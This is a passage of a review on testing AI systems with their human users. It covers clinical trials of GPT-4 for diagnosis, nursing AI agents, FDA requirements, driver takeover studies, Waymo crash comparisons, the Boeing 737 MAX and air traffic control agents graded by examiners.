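Doctors now use language models for much more open-ended work than reading scans, but the evidence for this use is weaker. In a randomized trial by Goh and others, physicians diagnosed written cases with GPT-4 or with conventional resources only. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives their scores as 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The physicians gained almost nothing from GPT-4 even though it scored 92% on its own.

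*Augmentation or erosion?* calls this the only randomized trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, but there is at least one more. According to *AI Consilium*, Everett and others (2026) tested having the AI give either the first opinion or the second. Physicians did better with both approaches than with conventional resources, though again not clearly better than the AI alone. So the null result with GPT-4 doesn't mean that language models can't help with diagnosis. The better results may come from better models, a better way of combining the two opinions, or both.

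*AI Consilium* also summarizes a second trial by Goh and others, on how to treat patients after diagnosis. Physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. A study that measured only scores would have missed the extra time, which matters in a busy clinic. *AI Consilium* cites a review by Wang and others, which found that clinicians with language models do better on average than those without them across several kinds of diagnostic task. The review also found a substantial risk that disappointing studies go unpublished, so the true average benefit is probably smaller.

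GPT-4 is an old model, and its successors would do better on the same cases. But these trials all gave physicians a complete written case, whereas in a real clinic the physician first has to get the facts from the patient. Bean and colleagues' trial with the public showed how much can go wrong when people describe their own symptoms.

Few researchers have tested newer AI systems in real nursing work. In *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched for studies of AI agents published up to September 2026. Of the 28 reports they found, 13 described a system that actually acted as an agent, meaning that it took several steps, adjusted them as it went, and used outside tools or handed work over. Only two of those 13 evaluated nurses and AI working together in live care. The others relied on simulations, stored data, expert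 ratings or similar substitutes.

The review found no good evidence that agents bring patients lasting benefit or reduce nurses' work over a whole episode of care, including time spent checking and correcting the agent's work. An agent that writes a patient's history in one minute saves no time if the nurse needs ten minutes to verify it. No one had studied what happens after an agent makes a mistake, such as who takes responsibility and how the patient gets redress.

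The figure of two covers only agents, so it leaves out other nursing AI such as CONCERN, which only produces a score. Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, looked more broadly for studies that could show whether machine learning changes nursing or midwifery care. They found ten evaluations of a system in use. Some reported fewer deaths, better responses to patients who were getting worse, or less time spent reviewing messages, but several of the controlled comparisons found no effect or were too imprecise to tell. Ten studies in more than 11 years is very little evidence, given that hospitals increasingly expect nurses to supervise AI.

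### What the FDA asks for

Developers might run more trials with clinicians if regulators required them. In the United States, whether developers must test their software with clinicians depends on what the software does.

Some software that advises doctors is not legally a medical device, so the FDA doesn't review it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 limits this exclusion to software that doesn't analyse medical images and that lets doctors review the basis for its recommendations, so that they needn't rely mainly on the software. This treats the doctor's ability to check the advice as a safeguard, but the errors still lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan, who had that ability, conventional sources and 20 hours of training. Developers who want to rely on the exclusion should have to show that doctors do check the advice, which the law doesn't require.

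The FDA is stricter about software that marks suspicious areas on scans. Its regulation requires evidence that the software helps people read the scans better, so accuracy on stored images isn't enough. For software that works without a specialist, it makes sense to focus on the AI's own accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a system that detects diabetic eye disease by itself and met the FDA's targets in a trial of 900 people, with a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

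For AI in general, the FDA has endorsed testing people and software together but doesn't require it. In 2021, the FDA and the British and Canadian regulators published ten non-binding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One of them emphasizes how the human-AI team performs, not just the model in isolation. The FDA's human factors tests, which need only 15 participants per user group, can't measure how often nurses accept a wrong score.

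None of this requires a developer to run a trial like MASAI or CONCERN before selling a system, but hospitals can ask for more than the FDA does. A hospital choosing between two early warning systems could reasonably prefer the one tested in a randomized trial, even if the other is more accurate on stored records.

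## What have tests found in driving and flying?

Engineers grade a car's automation on a scale from SAE International, a standards body. A Level 2 car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself, but the driver must always watch the road and step in when the car makes a mistake. In a Level 3 car, the driver can look away and must take over only when the car signals. A Level 4 car needs no driver in certain areas and conditions. Level 2 cars are on general sale, but Level 3 cars are very rare. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, runs Level 4 taxis in several American cities.

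Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments on how drivers take back control from automated systems, but they know little about whether driver-supervised automation prevents crashes on real roads. They do have crash records covering hundreds of millions of miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars.

### Notice, understand, decide, act

A takeover has four steps. The driver has to notice that something is wrong, either from a warning or from the road. A driver who has been reading then has to work out where the other cars are and how fast they are moving. The driver must next decide whether to brake or steer, and then do so accurately enough to avoid causing a different accident.

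Zhang, de Winter and others combined 129 studies in 2019 and found a mean takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. A car at 70 miles an hour travels 85 metres in that time. Researchers usually measure only until the driver first brakes or steers, so the figure doesn't show whether the driver responded correctly. Merat and others found in 2014 that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

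A short takeover time can be a bad sign. Gold and others (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds reacted sooner but generally drove worse. Drivers also take longer when they can. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when nothing was urgent. The median time was about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 if they had been reading a magazine, and the slowest driver took almost 26 seconds.

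Carmakers need to design for slow drivers. If 1% of drivers need more than ten seconds to take over and a fleet hands back control a million times a year, a ten-second warning will be too short for 10,000 of those takeovers, however fast the average driver is. Zhang and others also found that drivers were slower if they were holding a phone or tablet. Drivers were faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, which is another reason to report first failures separately.

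Most of these experiments gave drivers a warning. A Level 2 car often can't give one, because it doesn't detect its own mistake. Victor and others tested this situation on a track in 2018. Their 76 participants supervised a car that drove faultlessly for about half an hour. The vehicle ahead then moved aside to reveal a stationary object, and the automation did not respond. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, yet 21 (28%) hit the object because, although they had seen it, they expected the car to deal with it.

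This result is a serious problem for carmakers that rely on cameras to check where drivers are looking, because the cameras can show that a driver is looking at the hazard but not whether the driver intends to respond. Complacency also grows with experience. In a field trial by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with a Level 2 system as at the start.

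HFES asks developers to allow for low vigilance and competing tasks when they show that people can take over in time. A half-hour simulator session with a loud warning doesn't meet that standard. In a better test, people would use the car for several weeks and then face one unannounced failure, staged on a closed track.

### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

Nobody has shown convincingly that Level 2 driving systems prevent crashes. In 2024, IIHS and its sister organization, the Highway Loss Data Institute, examined crash and insurance records for Nissan and BMW cars and found little evidence that they did. Automatic emergency braking has a much better record, roughly halving the crashes in which a car runs into the one in front, according to Waymo. People are better suited to driving with emergency braking, which intervenes when they fail, than to supervising a Level 2 system, which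 drives and relies on them to intervene.

Manufacturers' own figures can make Level 2 systems look safer than they are, because people use them mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer. Suppose people driving by hand crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million miles in towns, and drive equally far in each. Overall, they crash 2.5 times per million miles. A system that works only on motorways and crashes 1.2 times per million miles appears to halve the crash rate, but it crashes 20% more often than people driving by hand on the same roads.

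In April 2024, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), finished reviewing 956 crashes in which Tesla drivers had reportedly been using Autopilot. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. Even five seconds is almost twice the average takeover time, so slow reactions alone probably don't explain most of these crashes. The drivers probably weren't looking, or expected the car to act.

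In January 2025, NHTSA stepped up an investigation of Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, after two crashes at night in which Fords hit stationary vehicles. In October 2025, it opened another into about 2.9 million Teslas, after 58 reports of cars breaking traffic laws under the company's more advanced Level 2 system. Some had driven through red lights or into oncoming lanes. In these events the driver has little time to intervene, because a car can enter a junction within a second or two of the driver realizing it won't stop.

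An investigation that starts from crashes can't show whether the same drivers would have crashed more or less often if they had been driving by hand. To show that, manufacturers would have to report how far people drive with the system on and off on each type of road. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS's summary of its research on driverless cars, still describes the main risks of Level 2 systems as too much trust and fatigue from monotonous supervision.

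### Waymo compared with human drivers

The most recent comparison of Waymo with human drivers in a peer-reviewed journal covers 56.7 million miles without a driver. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) divided the crashes into 11 types in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers did. The largest improvement was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections.

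The company has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The crash counts in this table follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes:

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | about 180 | about 1,020 | −82% |
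| An airbag going off in any vehicle | about 80 | about 440 | −82% |

These numbers depend on how researchers calculate the human crash rate. National averages would be misleading, because Waymo's taxis work in cities and, in these data, on ordinary streets. Waymo therefore uses crash records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding motorways. It gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous.

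When Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, it counts crashed vehicles for both. The average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes for humans and crashed vehicles for Waymo would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous as it is. For example, if two cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles but one crashed vehicle for every 100 miles.

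The hardest part of comparing driverless cars with human drivers is that their crashes are reported differently. Until June 2025, companies with driverless cars had to tell NHTSA about almost any contact, while people often don't report a dented bumper, or even an injury, to the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human crash rate to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

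IIHS, which is independent of Waymo, solved the problem differently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving Level 4 cars from several companies. For each crash, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company's name on it. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%.

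Between 2021 and 2024, driverless Waymo vehicles had 64 crashes that researchers judged people would report, in about 50 million miles. The rate was 68% lower than for human drivers in the same areas (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The researchers' judgement is subjective, but it probably favoured the human drivers. According to the reports, police were involved in only 68% of the crashes that the researchers considered clearly reportable.

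The two studies use very different crash rates for human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo estimates 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap. The rest is probably mostly due to the area covered, since IIHS averages over a wide urban region and Waymo concentrates on the streets its taxis use. Across all cities, comparing Waymo's latest injury crash rate with the IIHS benchmark would lower the estimated reduction in injury crashes from 82% to about 55%. This comparison is biased against Waymo because it includes minor Waymo crashes that IIHS would leave out. Waymo's injury crash rate is lower than the human rate under either benchmark, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

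### Objections and replies

Some critics say the average driver is too low a standard. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) makes this point in its title, and Teoh and colleagues agree that a lower crash rate than human drivers doesn't make a car "safe". The human rate includes crashes by drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, whereas HFES would compare a driverless car with experienced, unimpaired drivers. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its taxis' effect on today's roads, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

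Both sides have a point, but Waymo's lead over the average driver is large. If careful drivers had half the average driver's rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be about 64% lower than theirs. The company has also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These are Waymo's own simulations, so they are weaker evidence than the road data.

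Others say that Waymo should compare its cars with professional drivers, the people they would replace. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* claimed that the city's taxis and other hired cars were 14 times safer than the average driver in the city, and that Waymo had more severe crashes than they did. The researchers later retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note on *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers* (Nessen, 2026). Professional drivers are still the fairest benchmark for a taxi, but Waymo says that no public data on their crashes and mileage allow the comparison.

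Empty cars also lower the injury rate, since nobody inside can get hurt. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymos in their sample had no occupants. Of the crashes involving empty Waymos, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those involving occupied ones. But airbags go off whether or not the car is empty, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by the same 82% as injuries, so empty cars can explain only part of the benefit.

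Waymo's cars can also get advice from remote workers in confusing situations, so the crash rates reflect the cars and those workers together. If the company hired less experienced staff or gave each of them more cars, the old figures might no longer apply. The remote workers are users too, and Waymo should test them with planted failures, like anyone else who has to correct an AI.

Waymo counts every crash, whoever caused it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that they were mostly cases of human drivers hitting Waymos. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes they studied. Waymos ran into the car in front 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also hit from behind 40% less often,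 although that difference could be due to chance. This is some evidence against the suspicion that robotaxis brake so abruptly that other drivers hit them.

Waymo's results don't extend to other companies, which publish little or nothing about their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) therefore compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. If intersection crashes fall by more than crashes in general, they become a smaller share of the total, which can be measured without knowing the mileage. The study covers every company that reports to NHTSA, and its results are consistent with Waymo's. But a company could have the same mix as Waymo and ten times its crash rate.

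A good average safety record does not excuse individual failures. In 2026, the US National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation after a Waymo self-driving car hit a nine-year-old near a school, causing minor injuries.

### Too few miles to judge deaths

Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistical test of deaths alone. In the records that Teoh and colleagues collected, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had 1.1 fatal crashes on average over the 50 million Waymo miles in the IIHS study, and none about a third of the time. Waymo's cars had none, which is very weak evidence that they have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers.

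Over the 271 million miles Waymo has driven, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes. That distance is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but their figure assumes that no one dies, and at least two people have died in crashes involving a Waymo. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo and was then struck by another car.

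If Waymo had the same rate of fatal crashes as human drivers, it would have two or fewer over this distance about 6% of the time. The data therefore suggest but don't establish that Waymo's death rate is lower. The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, and at its current pace Waymo may drive enough miles to test this directly within a year or two.

### Careful and competent drivers in law

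British law sets a higher standard than the average driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer overall. A car slightly safer than the average driver would meet the second aim but could fall short of the first. Waymo's crash rates are mainly evidence about the second aim.

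The words come from the law on careless and dangerous driving, where courts apply them to one driver's conduct at a time. They are harder to express as a crash rate. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. In 2025 it announced that it would permit small pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026.

The main international rule for Level 3 cars is United Nations Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021 for slow motorway traffic and has allowed speeds of up to 130 kilometres an hour since 2023. It forbids the car from causing collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. In cases such as another car cutting in, a collision counts as preventable if a competent and careful driver could have avoided it. The regulation models this driver as taking 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.

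After requesting that the driver take over, the car must wait at least ten seconds before it starts to bring itself to a safe stop, except in an emergency. In takeover experiments, ten seconds is enough for most people but not for the slowest. The rule still works because the car must stop safely if nobody responds. Level 2 systems don't provide this protection when the driver misses an error that triggers no warning.

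A broader UN regulation would also cover driverless cars. It would rely on the manufacturer's documented safety case, audits, tests and monitoring after sale. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it for a final vote in June. New UN regulations take at least six months to come into force after adoption, so this one can't yet be binding in December 2026.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

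Aviation's clearest example of failed user testing involved automation with fixed rules, not machine learning. Boeing gave the 737 MAX a system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

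When Boeing analyzed what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, it assumed that pilots would easily recognize the problem, pull back on the controls, adjust the aircraft's trim to relieve the force, and follow a memorized procedure. On that assumption, it rated the hazard as "major" but not catastrophic. US guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond within about four seconds.

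The company tested these assumptions in a simulator, where its engineers made the tail surface move as MCAS would have moved it but did not simulate the broken sensor that caused the fault. In a real aircraft, the same bad reading also shook the control column to warn of a stall and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude. The pilots on the two flights therefore had to explain several symptoms at once, some of which suggested the wrong problem, rather than the single symptom tested in the simulator.

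The two crews had trouble at different steps of the takeover. The Lion Air pilots noticed that the nose kept dropping and countered it more than 20 times, but they didn't identify the cause, MCAS, which Boeing had left out of their manual. The Ethiopian crew had read a bulletin that Boeing issued after the first crash, and they correctly switched off the electric trim as it advised. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the manual trim wheel far enough.

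Boeing had a warning in 2012, when one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic, according to a 2020 congressional investigation. Test pilots are more skilled than most airline pilots, so Boeing should have treated this response time as a best case, but it kept assuming that pilots would respond within four seconds.

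In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. The most urgent was that Boeing should reassess the MAX, accounting for how all the alerts a fault can produce affect the pilots' response. The NTSB wanted the same check for other airliners whose safety depends on the crew acting immediately and correctly. It also asked the FAA to develop better ways of testing assumptions about pilots, with help from human factors experts, and to write those methods into its rules. The remaining recommendations included cockpit tools that help pilots tell which of many alerts matters most.

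After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors, activates only once per event and never overpowers the pilot. Before the MAX returned to service in late 2020, regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union tested the new procedures and training on representative users, airline crews with varied experience.

Congress made part of this permanent in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must evaluate a new aircraft using pilots with different levels of experience, drawn from the airlines expected to fly it. They must also tell the FAA about safety-critical systems such as MCAS and make realistic assumptions about how long crews take to respond. But the law can't guarantee a realistic test. Ordinary airline pilots would probably also have handled Boeing's original simulation well, because it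 left out most of the alerts.

### Air traffic control agents under examination

Air traffic controllers still decide by themselves how to keep aircraft apart. Their tools can predict a conflict but don't suggest what to do about it. NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, is working with two research institutions on software agents that would make those decisions. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) gave two prototypes the practical exams that NATS sets its trainees.

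The exams come from a five-month course that follows requirements set by the UK's aviation regulator. Each agent controlled fictional airspace in three half-hour simulations that its developers had not seen beforehand. College instructors watched, wrote a report on each run and graded four skills. A certified assessor then read all the reports and decided whether each skill was satisfactory. A trainee must be satisfactory in all four to pass.

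One agent, Hawk, follows rules based on interviews with experts. The other, Falcon, searches for efficient routes with an optimization algorithm. Neither is a language model.

| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
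| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

The safety results show that examiners can find problems that a computer's score misses. Neither agent let aircraft come closer than the permitted minimum, so a program that counted such violations would have given both full marks. But controllers learn to give instructions that remain safe even if the wind changes, a pilot responds slowly or nobody issues another instruction. The assessor found that Hawk had failed to ensure separation in this way six times and had given one unsafe instruction, so the aircraft had stayed apart partly by luck.

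Human examiners can be inconsistent, so Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors grade each of 19 recorded runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, which is better described as moderate agreement, though the researchers call it strong. The instructors agreed far more than they would have by chance, and they were no less consistent when grading agents than when grading trainees. A pass or fail could still depend on which instructor graded the run, which is a good reason to have an assessor review several reports.

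Hawk's improvement also deserves some caution because the developers revised it after reading the comments on its first exam. If the second exam used the same three exercises, Hawk may have learned to handle those exercises better than new traffic. The exam also left out communication and human factors, two of the six skills that trainees need, because the agents send their instructions directly to the simulator.

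The instructors in this study acted as examiners rather than users. They judged the agent's work with undivided attention, and no outcome depended on whether they intervened. Their grades measure how well the agent controls traffic alone, as judged by people instead of a program. A user test would put working controllers in charge of the airspace, with Hawk issuing or proposing instructions, and record how often they noticed an unsafe instruction in time to correct it. The test would include long quiet periods and compare the results with those of the same controllers working without Hawk. A controller who has watched Hawk work well for three months may miss the six failures to ensure separation, even if an instructor looking for mistakes would spot them all.
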